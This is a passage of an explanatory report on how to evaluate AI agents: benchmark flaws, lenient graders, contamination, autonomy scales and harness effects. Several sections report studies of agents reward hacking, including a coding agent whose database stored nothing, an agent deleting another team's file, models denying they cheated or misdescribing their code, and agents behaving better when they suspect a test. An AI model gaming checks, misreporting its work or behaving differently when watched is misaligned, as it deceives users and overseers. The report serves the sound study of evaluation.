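Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score and treat it as a separate condition that an agent has to meet whatever its other scores. If safety were averaged in, an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a disaster the other 1 per cent could still have an excellent score.

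In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even though accuracy rose. A company therefore can't assume that a newer model with a higher score is more dependable.

Other industries set far stricter marks. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and the highest grade of an industrial safety standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Testing alone can hardly establish such rates. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails less than 5 per cent of the time, testers need 59 independent attempts with no failures. For 1 per cent they need 299, and for 1 in 100,000 about 300,000. If the assistant completed ten tool tasks perfectly, testers could conclude with the same confidence only that it succeeds at least 74 per cent of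 the time.

### Levels with a threshold for every ability

Some proposals grade an agent's autonomy by setting pass marks for many abilities at once. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) adapts a scale that ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. Its main levels run from fixed scripts (AAI-0) to artificial general intelligence (AAI-4), which for Chojecki includes matching human professionals in every tested area. Ten abilities, such as planning, memory and self-revision, each get a score between 0 and 1. An agent must meet a level's thresholds to reach it. The higher levels also require evidence that the agent keeps improving by itself and keeps working when its tools change.

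*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), also by Chojecki, states the all-must-pass rule in general form: for every ability *f*,

score on *f* ≥ threshold for *f* at that level

Here, an agent's score for an ability is its lowest result across the test suites for that ability, so adding a suite can lower the agent's level but never raise it.

The rule stops an agent from making up for a serious weakness with a strength elsewhere. If scores were averaged, an agent that repairs software very well but cannot arrange a meeting might qualify as an office assistant. EverydayBench's minimum score of 3 for each part of a job serves the same purpose, although removing it would have changed the result of only 5 of the 1,463 runs.

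But a long list of thresholds also makes the result depend more on chance. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of nine thresholds, and the results are independent, it meets all nine only 39 per cent of the time. Narrowly missing one threshold has the same effect on its level as missing all nine.

Whether an agent meets a threshold also depends on how its score is scaled. Chojecki sets 0 at a strong existing system and 1 at a target such as an expert team. Suppose an agent gets 80 per cent of planning tasks right, the existing system 50 per cent and the experts 90 per cent. The agent's score is (80 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50), or 0.75, which meets the threshold of 0.7 for AAI-3. If the testers choose a better existing system that gets 60 per cent right, the same agent scores 0.67 and falls below the threshold.

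#### Simulated agents

Chojecki's Kardashev-style paper contains a simulation with invented scores for four types of system, but no tests of real agents. Chojecki describes the most advanced type, the "Orchestrator", as approaching AAI-3.

| Ability | Threshold for AAI-3 | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Generality | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Planning | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.60 |
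| Tool use | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Self-revision | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Coordination | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Knowledge of the world | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Output for its cost | 0.60 | 0.48 |

It meets one of the nine thresholds. "Approaches" fairly describes the small gaps, but a near miss still fails under the all-must-pass rule.

The simulation also doesn't follow the paper's formula for an overall score. The formula is a weighted geometric mean, so the result is zero whenever any ability scores zero. Another simulated system scores 0.00 for self-revision but 0.40 overall. Even if the 0.00 is a small number rounded down, the formula would give at most about 0.2.

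Invented scores can illustrate how to fill in a report and expose mistakes like this one before anyone tests a real system. They can't show that 0.7 is a better threshold than 0.6, that real agents acquire the abilities in this order, or that an agent at AAI-3 behaves differently from one just below it. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* includes no experiments, simulated or real.

The Kardashev-style paper also includes a proof that an AAI-3 agent will eventually become superintelligent. One of the proof's assumptions is that every ability below the next threshold keeps rising at some minimum rate. Such an ability will eventually cross any threshold, so the open question is whether real agents would meet the assumption.

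### Necessary and sufficient evidence

A test gives necessary evidence of an ability if every agent with the ability would pass it. Failing then rules the ability out, but passing does not establish it. A test gives sufficient evidence if only agents with the ability would pass. Passing then establishes the ability, but an agent that fails may still have it. Luck plays a part in any run, so real tests only approximate these two kinds of evidence.

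Autonomous replication is a broad ability in which an agent earns money, rents computers, installs copies of itself and adapts when something stops working. Almost any agent that could do all this could also open an email account, install a small language model on a rented server and fix a minor bug in its own browsing tool. These simpler tasks are therefore close to necessary for replication, and an agent that fails at them even with a good harness and several attempts probably can't replicate. Passing them is far from sufficient, though, because the agent may still be unable to earn any money or to cope when a service it relies on shuts down.

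Passing a harder task can be better evidence of an ability, but failing it does not rule the ability out. An agent that fails to build a shop's website for a paying client, for example, might still earn money some other way. Testers who want to rule out a danger can choose tasks somewhat easier than the dangerous activity itself and treat a pass as a reason to investigate, but testers who want to show that a product works need tasks at least as hard as the real work.

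A test can be much better at ruling out an ability than at establishing it. Suppose 20 of 100 agents could run an office's calendar unsupervised. If 95 per cent of those 20 pass a test suite, and so do 40 per cent of the other 80, then 51 agents pass, but only 19 of them have the ability. Only one of the 49 that fail has it. A customer could reasonably reject an assistant for failing the suite, but would need to see it pass harder and more varied tasks before letting it run the calendar unsupervised.

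## How can an agent pass without having the ability?

Of the 51 agents that passed the imaginary calendar suite, 32 could not run an office's calendar unsupervised. An agent can pass without the ability in four main ways. The task may not require the full ability, the grader may accept wrong work, the agent may have seen the answer before, or it may behave differently because it is being tested, for instance by cheating. Developers need to know which of these happened, because a better grader won't help if the agent has already seen the answer.

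### Tasks that require less than the ability

The simplest case is a task that an agent can pass by doing nothing, such as the impossible requests that make up 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6 per cent of its retail tasks. A few other τ-bench tasks only check whether the reply contains certain text from the database, so an agent could pass them by copying out the whole database.

The invented suite would have the same fault if the company added a task in which the office assistant should refuse to delete a colleague's appointment, and the grader checked only that the calendar was unchanged. A better task would ask the assistant to cancel all of Friday's meetings when one of them belongs to a colleague. The assistant would have to delete the other meetings and leave the colleague's alone, so an idle agent would fail.

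Zhu and colleagues collected faults like these in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published in July 2025. They started from 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI developers used or that had won conference awards. They added known flaws from earlier studies, good practice from software testing and their own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist's three parts cover task validity, outcome validity and how the results are reported.

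Zhu and colleagues then applied it to ten of the benchmarks: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Where possible, they ran experiments to measure how much a flaw changed the scores.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
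| SWE-Lancer (software features) | Agents could overwrite the tests that would grade them | 100% possible without solving any task |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Agents could pass by doing nothing or by listing every possible answer | Up to 40% too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The tests never varied the shape of the input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The graders accepted irrelevant text and some empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
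| OSWorld, Chrome section (operating a browser) | Websites had changed since the tasks were written | 28 points too low |

These figures show how wrong a score can be, but they are not typical errors for agent benchmarks. Some describe what an agent could get by exploiting the flaw, and the score of an agent that doesn't exploit it might hardly change.

Unusually consistent success can also reveal a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent had to make an application contact a forbidden server, and the grader checked whether the server had received a request. Agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a bug, and they found that agents could contact the server directly without attacking the application. After they blocked this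 route, success rates fell by 10 per cent.

A task without shortcuts may still cover only a small part of the ability. Bean and colleagues examined this problem in a November 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks from the proceedings of leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts in machine learning and language processing read the articles. Of the benchmarks, 78.2 per cent came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3 per cent took all their tasks from easily obtained data. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

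The percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer can easily avoid the problem of a missing definition. For its lowest level, the company could define "tool use" as carrying out complete requests with the assistant's own calendar, inbox, contact list and folder, and add that the level does not cover unfamiliar tools or requests with missing details. Readers would then know what a score of nine out of ten means.

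### Graders that accept wrong work

In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors. The grader runs the agent's program and a correct one on the same random numbers and compares the results. The numbers always come in arrays of the same shape and memory layout, so a program can pass even if it would fail on arrays with a different shape or layout.

Adding test inputs helps only if wrong programs give different answers from correct ones on some of them. Suppose an agent has to write a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the grader tries only −3, −1 and −7, the correct answer is zero for all three, so a program that always returns zero would pass. It would still pass if the grader added a million more negative numbers. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites EvalPlus, which added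 many generated inputs to the tests of an older set of programming problems and exposed wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted.

A grader can also look for a sign of success that can appear even when the agent has failed. Some attacks in CVE-Bench work by making a database pause, and the grader checked for them by searching the database's log for the command SLEEP. But the command can appear in the log without running. This mistake alone raised measured performance by 32.5 per cent.

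#### Errors of model graders

Developers may check a language model's grades against people's by counting the share of verdicts that match, which can be misleading. Suppose people judge 90 of 100 agendas to be good. A model grader that passes every agenda agrees with them 90 per cent of the time, even though it passes all ten bad ones. A statistic that corrects for chance agreement, such as kappa, would be zero for this grader.

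Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban chose the papers to cover particular types of study, so the share may differ in the field as a whole. The count is fairly reliable, because Caban and three language models each coded all the papers and mostly agreed. They agreed less about whether each paper's statistic suited its design, and their figures for the share of papers with an unsuitable, incomplete or missing statistic ranged from 60.7 to 84.4 per cent.

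The harm from a lenient grader depends on the agent. Suppose a grader passes 98 per cent of good work and 20 per cent of bad work.

| Agent's true success rate | Measured pass rate | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 59% | 17% |
| 10% | 28% | 65% |

The same grader gives a strong agent few false passes, but most of a weak agent's passes are false. A company that checked its grader only on a strong agent's work would see few bad results, and could easily miss how often the grader accepts them.

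Caban also proposes a model of how errors build up. If task design preserves 70 per cent of the "valid signal", a simulated environment 80 per cent and the grader 75 per cent, then at most 42 per cent is left (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). In this model, a good grader cannot make up for a bad task. Caban presents the model as a heuristic and doesn't claim to have proved it. Nobody has published the numbers needed to apply it in full. Caban examined five configurations of well-known agent benchmarks and could not quantify the grading stage for any of them.

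Many customer-service tests use a language model to play the customer. In an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, which Caban cites, changing that model changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Agents scored higher with simulated customers than with real ones on moderately difficult tasks, and lower on hard ones. Two graders could agree about every simulated conversation and still be wrong about how the agent treats real customers. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that agreement between judges is not enough to support a claim about a product unless the tasks and people in the test match that claim.

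### Answers the agent has seen before

Contamination means that test tasks or their answers were in a model's training data. Suppose the company had published its fix for the calendar bug in April, and a developer later tested the assistant with a model whose training data ran to June. The assistant might reproduce the published fix, which adds seven calendar days where the old code added 168 hours, without working out why the meeting had moved. The grader would be right to accept the patch, but the pass would be weak evidence that the assistant can diagnose a bug that wasn't in the training data.

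If a model has memorised a share *c* of the tasks and succeeds on the others at a rate *p*, its expected score is

score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*

A model that can reproduce 30 per cent of the answers from its training data and solves half of the other tasks would score 65 per cent. On fresh tasks of the same difficulty, it would score 50 per cent. A lower score on fresh tasks may be due to contamination or to the new tasks being harder. Testers can check the difficulty by running both sets on an older model whose training ended before the original tasks were public. If it does equally well on both, the difficulty is probably similar.

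Reusing old material increases the risk of leaks. Bean and colleagues found that well over a third of the benchmarks they reviewed took data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, lists leaked data as one reason many public benchmarks are no longer valid. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified partly because fixes had leaked. *TILES* (2026), a benchmark of business software tasks, notes that leaks are hard to detect afterwards. Some of its tasks therefore have answers that depend on one organisation's private systems, so a model cannot have learned them from public text.

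An in-house suite has this advantage if the company keeps it private. But developers can still, in effect, fit the assistant's harness to the tasks, even if the model has never seen them. If they rerun the same five goal chains after every change to the assistant's prompt, they may end up with a prompt that suits those five and no others.

Some prior knowledge is legitimate. A model can fairly use what it remembers about Python on a Python task, and a customer benefits if it already knows a popular calendar's functions. Prior knowledge is a problem only when the test is meant to support a claim about something else, such as learning unfamiliar tools.

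### Agents that cheat

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high score by exploiting a weakness in the task or the grader. Hamin and Edelman trace the term to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for reaching a goal. If a training task has a loophole, the model can learn to use it, and may then look for loopholes in tests too. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identify eight recurring benchmark flaws from past incidents and argue that designers should protect a benchmark from the agents it tests.

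#### The database that stored nothing

In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) retells an example from a talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name (the key) and returns it on request. The agent made it about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test even though it had stopped storing anything.

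The trick worked because the test values followed a predictable pattern. Suppose the test always saved "value-17" under key 17. The program could throw the value away and build "value-17" from the key when the test looked up key 17. That is faster than storing and retrieving the value, and it gives the correct answer in the test. But a customer who had saved a phone number under key 17 would also get "value-17" back.

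*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, including Stoica, 2026) uses this case to separate two faults. The requirement gap is anything people want from a program that its written requirements omit or distort. Nobody had written that the database must store whatever values its users supply, because it seemed too obvious to mention. The model gap is the difference between test conditions and real use ("model" here means the testers' picture of the world, not a language model). The test used predictable values, but users can supply any value.

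Correcting one fault does not correct the other. If the developers had added the requirement but kept the predictable values, the tests would still have accepted the program. Random values would have caught this program, but the requirement would still be missing from the specification. A mathematical proof that the program met its written requirements under the test conditions would not have helped either, because such a proof does not check for missing requirements or predictable test values.

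#### How common is cheating?

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 per cent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating here includes more than fooling a grader. In one example, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

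A model's cheating rate on one test does not carry over to another. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, gives 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports about 10 per cent for Fable and 30 per cent for Opus on a different benchmark, which is still in development. Developers therefore have to check for cheating in their own suite, even if the model has a good record elsewhere.

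Cheating can account for a large part of a score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but an audit of every transcript found cheating in 37.1 per cent of the passes. Excluding those passes lowered the average to 26.1 per cent. Cheating had inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. Earlier audits of the same kind of task had found far less cheating; one by NIST, the US government's standards institute, found it in 0.3 per cent of its logs.

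Telling agents not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. With the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still got passes by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the instructions than without them. Lorica recommends enforcing important limits in software, for example by removing an agent's access to a system it should not use.

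Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is also unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A second model can do better by reading what the agent did. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was very good at recognising clear cases of cheating on programming problems, and that extra hidden tests added little. But the second model has to check the work itself rather than the agent's description of it. In a few of peralice's runs, Fable 5.2 said its solution used different numbers from those in its code, and this false description at first made the grader look mistaken.

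### Agents that suspect a test

An agent's test score is useful as a prediction only if the agent behaves much the same way when it isn't being tested. Hsu and Arnesen write in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often recognise a test, speculate about its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response. Testers can look for signs of this in an agent's written reasoning, but such checks may become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening in its tests of models before release.

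An agent that suspects it is being tested can behave better than it would in use. In one environment with a tempting shortcut, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that this was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the results tentative, and they come from a single environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak grader, where nothing had been planted to tempt it. A low cheating rate in an obvious test of honesty may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent behaves in ordinary work.

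Agents can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The tests covered how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was about.

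Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their scores. Naming the correct purpose of the test raised the scores substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered them. This need not conflict with the result for Fable 5.2, because the line in that experiment described the benchmark as measuring behaviour, which hints at its purpose, and the models were different.

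In the test with the planted calendar bug, the office assistant could guess wrongly what is being tested. It has to list next week's meetings, and the developers want to know whether it notices that the calendar disagrees with an invitation. If it thinks the test is about following instructions exactly, it may list the meetings without mentioning the disagreement. The developers would then conclude that it can't notice such faults, even though it noticed this one.

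### Able agents that fail

A low score can also mislead. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which describes agents that build benchmarks, warns that a broken task, an impossible requirement or a faulty grader can produce the same low score as a task that is really too hard. A developer who wants a difficult benchmark may be tempted to keep these flawed tasks.

OSWorld is the clearest case of able agents failing in the audit by Zhu and colleagues. Its graders checked for particular elements on live web pages, and by the time of the audit, changes to the websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. A leading open-source agent scored 28 points lower than it should have. The tasks worked when they were written, so a single check at publication would not have prevented the error. Other able agents have failed because a website limited their requests, or because a grader required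 an answer format that the task had not specified.

Budgets can have the same effect. The meeting chain takes at least six tool calls. If the company allowed exactly six, an assistant that rechecked the calendar before sending the agenda would run out of calls and fail, while a careless one that skipped the check would pass. Most unsuccessful runs in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* ran out of time, so their scores partly reflect the time limit. Budgets are reasonable when cost or speed matters to users, but the company should say the score measures success within that budget.

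Both kinds of error can occur in the same suite and cancel out in its average. If one broken task fails every agent and another passes every agent, even one that does nothing, the average may look plausible although neither task measures anything.

### Controls for a small suite

The company's suite has only 16 tasks, so its developers can afford to check all of them.

| Control | Failure it catches |
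|---|---|
| Run an agent that does nothing | A task that an agent can pass by inaction |
| Run a reference solution under the same limits | An impossible task, an over-strict grader or a tight budget |
| Submit work that is deliberately wrong | A grader that is too lenient |
| Read the transcripts | Cheating, shortcuts and failures caused by the harness |
| Write fresh tasks after the agent is finished | Memorised answers, or a harness that suits only the old tasks |
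| Repeat failed tasks with twice the budget | An able agent that ran out of time or calls |

An agent that does nothing should score zero on all three levels. The repair level has this check built in, because a fail-to-pass test has to fail on the unchanged code. The developers still have to run the idle agent on the tool tasks and goal chains, and any task it passes needs a new starting state or a better grader.

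A developer can create a reference solution by arranging the meeting by hand, using the assistant's tools and no more calls than it gets. If the grader rejects the result, the task is at fault. A second correct solution, such as one that books a different free hour, would show whether the grader accepts only the hour its author had in mind. Wrong solutions test whether the grader accepts work it should reject. The developer might book the right hour on the wrong day, send the agenda to only half of the guests, or submit the calendar patch that subtracts an hour in March and leaves October broken. The existing tests would accept that patch, which would show that another test is needed.

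The assistant passed 13 tasks and failed three, and the developers can read all 16 transcripts. They should read the passes as carefully as the failures, because people seldom investigate good results. Even if none of the 13 passes involved cheating, the assistant might still cheat on other tasks. An agent that cheats in one pass out of ten has about a 25 per cent chance of producing 13 passes in a row without cheating (0.9¹³).

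Fresh tasks have to come after the last change to the prompt and the tools, or they will soon be as familiar as the old ones. With five new chains, the company could detect only a very large drop in the success rate. For example, the assistant might complete three of the five old chains and one of the five new ones. If the two sets were equally hard and four of the ten chains succeeded overall, the new set would have at most one success about 26 per cent of the time by chance. Twenty new chains would be much more informative.

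*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Meta, automates some of this work. It describes an agent that builds coding benchmarks from an organisation's own code changes and repairs them until they pass a set of automatic checks. The agent runs models whose relative strength is already known, to see whether the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers also tested the checks with a deliberately trivial benchmark and five broken graders, all of which failed. When they shuffled the models' names so that there was no true order to find, a benchmark passed in at most 1.4 per cent of simulations.

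The company could do a simple version of this by running one much weaker model in the assistant's harness. If the weaker model also passed nine tool tasks and three chains, the suite would be too easy or too noisy to support a claim about the stronger one. Shahidi and colleagues describe their checks as necessary but not sufficient, and the same is true of the controls in the table. A set of spelling questions would give no evidence that an agent can arrange a meeting, yet it could pass nearly all of these controls. An idle agent would score zero, a reference solution would get full marks, and strong models would beat weak ones.

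## Does a suite built from a system's own tools favour that system?

Suppose the developers of an office assistant want to show that it is better than another company's. They run both on their in-house suite, and the rival scores lower. Even if the tasks are sound and the graders accurate, part of the gap may be a home advantage, meaning that it comes from who built the suite.

A suite built from a company's own tools is the right test for a claim about those tools, such as "The assistant works with our calendar and our inbox." Home advantage becomes a problem when the company claims that its assistant beats a rival or is good at using tools in general.

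### How a home advantage arises

When developers build a suite from an assistant's own tools, they can write tasks only for the tools it has. Suppose 60 per cent of office workers' requests involve calendars, email, contacts or files, which the assistant has tools for, and the rest involve things like booking rooms and filing expenses, which it doesn't. The assistant handles 90 per cent of the first kind and none of the second, while a rival handles 75 per cent of each. The assistant would score 90 per cent on the in-house suite against the rival's 75, but would handle only 54 per cent of all requests, while the rival would still handle 75.

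The developers have also had time to fit the assistant to the tools. They wrote the tool descriptions with one model in mind and reworded them whenever a calendar task failed, whereas the rival reads them for the first time. Training can have a stronger effect than wording. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on transcripts from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. The change affected models without that training much less.

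The repair level has its own bias, because it leaves out bugs that nobody managed to fix. Developers usually need a working fix before they can confirm that a fail-to-pass test is correct. If the bugs also come from the assistant's own code, its prompt may already contain notes on how that code works.

A limit on tool calls can also favour the system whose tools the suite was built from. The dentist task allows five calls, which is generous for an assistant whose calendar has a single "add" function. A rival would run out if its calendar required six calls to open a day, check for clashes, create a draft, fill it in, save it and confirm. Liu and Han found that one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in a simpler harness on the same programming tasks, so a limit that suits one harness can stop the model before it finishes in another.

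Finally, the company can set its pass marks after seeing the results. Suppose both assistants have a 60 per cent chance of completing any goal chain, and each attempts five. The company's assistant will complete more chains by luck 37 per cent of the time, and the company can then choose a mark that only its own assistant reaches. If the mark is fixed in advance at three chains, the chance that only the company's assistant passes is 22 per cent.

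Researchers have measured two other sources of bias more directly. An agent may be poorly connected to a test, or a model may write or grade its own test.

### What a poor connection can cost

An adapter is the software that connects an agent to a benchmark. It gives the agent the task, lets it work in the test environment and passes the result to the grader. A company that tests a rival's agent usually has to write an adapter for that agent, and has little reason to spend long on it.

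Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, compared two adapters for OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, on 350 real software issues. The model was GLM 5.1 both times. With a bare adapter, the agent resolved 19.3 per cent of the issues, and with a full one it resolved 71.2 per cent. (Liu and Han quote 19.1 and 73.4 per cent for this comparison.)

With the bare adapter, the benchmark could not apply the agent's patch to the project's code in 69.1 per cent of tasks, so the agent failed them whether or not it had found the right fix. The full adapter collects changes from the files the agent edited, whatever the agent writes in its final message, and the benchmark could not apply fewer than 1.5 per cent of its patches. Among patches that the benchmark could apply, roughly 62 per cent passed with the bare adapter and 72 per cent with the full one. Most of the 52-point difference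 in overall pass rates therefore came from how the adapters delivered patches to the benchmark.

When Zheng and colleagues ran GLM 5.1 in seven harnesses, each with a proper adapter, scores ranged from 62.9 to 73.1 per cent. A careless adapter could therefore lower a rival's score by five times the gap between the best and worst of these harnesses.

Some adapters work in general but fail on particular tasks. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, connected more than 80 benchmarks, including GAIA2, to a common system. Four GAIA2 tasks reached human review. In all four, the adapter never triggered the simulated events that the grader was waiting for, so every attempt ran out of time no matter what the agent did.

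Using the same harness for two models can still favour one of them. *kw-bench* (2026) examined why harnesses from AI laboratories did worse with other makers' models. Claude Code showed PDF pages to the model as images, which suits a model with Claude's vision. Codex, OpenAI's harness, had editing and search tools that the non-OpenAI model could not call because of their format. Some default settings also depended on the harness recognising the model and having its context limit on record.

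### Evidence that harnesses matter a lot

If the company tests a rival's model in its own harness, the advantage to the company's model depends partly on how much changing the harness can alter a score. Published estimates of this effect differ widely.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected some of the largest differences in score between harnesses. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent in SEAL, a standard harness, and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in SEAL. On SWE-bench Verified, xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6 per cent in the independent harness SWE-agent and 72 to 75 per cent in xAI's own. Adding one search tool to an otherwise identical setup reversed the order of two models on SWE-bench Pro.

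The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* contains even larger swings. It covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, and it compares harnesses built for one kind of task with a generalist harness that works on several. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues report these results from the leaderboard:

| Model | SWE-agent, built for programming | Generalist harness |
|---|---|---|
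| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 46% | 12% |

For o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 points. The specialised harness won 11 of 12 comparisons on this benchmark, and another specialised harness won 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench. A company that developed its harness around calendar tasks would have a similar advantage over a rival with a general-purpose harness, and that advantage could be a real benefit to customers who need help with calendars.

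One harness in the leaderboard had an unfair advantage because its prompt contained worked examples, some of which were tasks from the benchmark itself. The harness was part of the official code for τ-bench. The researchers noticed the problem only after they had paid for the runs, and they removed the harness from their analysis.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the harness often matters more than the model when leading models of similar strength do long tasks. Much of their evidence comes from public leaderboards, where entries may differ in more than the harness and few entrants repeat a run.

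### Evidence that harnesses matter little

Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each. Every model ran in its maker's harness and in Terminus-2, which all eight shared. Adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the scores of the best and worst models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, 5.2 times the difference of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses.

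*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents sort scattered notes and messages into folders, using all 45 combinations of nine models and five harnesses. The models' average scores spanned about 27 points, while the average effect of each harness was below one point. GPT-6.1 Sol came first in every harness, with scores from 80.9 to 83.2.

Liu and Han asked whether changing the harness makes more difference than simply running the same agent again. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model one command-line tool. For 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, they counted how many switched between pass and fail from one run to another:

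| What changed between the two runs | Tasks with a different result (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Each harness scored highest with at least one model, so none led consistently. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve score differences between two harnesses were reliably within 5 points.

A harness effect that appears in one run may not appear in another. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. That difference was statistically significant within the second run, but not when both runs were combined. Liu and Han also cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged agent differed by up to 6 points. Luck could therefore account for part of the 9.5 points that Claude Opus 4.5 gained in Claude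 Code, but could hardly account for a 34-point swing.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Shi and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so we would expect a wide range between models. Zhang and colleagues make their claim only for models of similar strength. The range between harnesses, 0.087 or 8.7 points, looks small next to the gap between a tiny model and a leading one, but it is larger than the 4.9 points between the six leading models in SEAL.

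Averages hide the rest. An agent's score can be split into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + pairing effect + run-to-run variation

The harness effect is how much better one harness does than the others, averaged over all models. The pairing effect is the remaining difference when a particular model does unusually well or badly in a particular harness. For example, *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in two harnesses on 98 laboratory science tasks.

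| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Claude Code's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32.9 | 47.0 | +14.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.8 | 47.4 | +6.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 37.6 | 32.0 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.6 | 22.1 | −15.5 |
| Average | 37.2 | 37.1 | −0.1 |

The two harnesses produce almost the same average score, but each model's score differs by at least five points between them. A study that reported only the average harness effect would miss these differences.

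*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) measured the harness effect and the pairing effect in medical work by running five open models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. The two effects together accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores. Harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent produced an answer than in how good the answers were.

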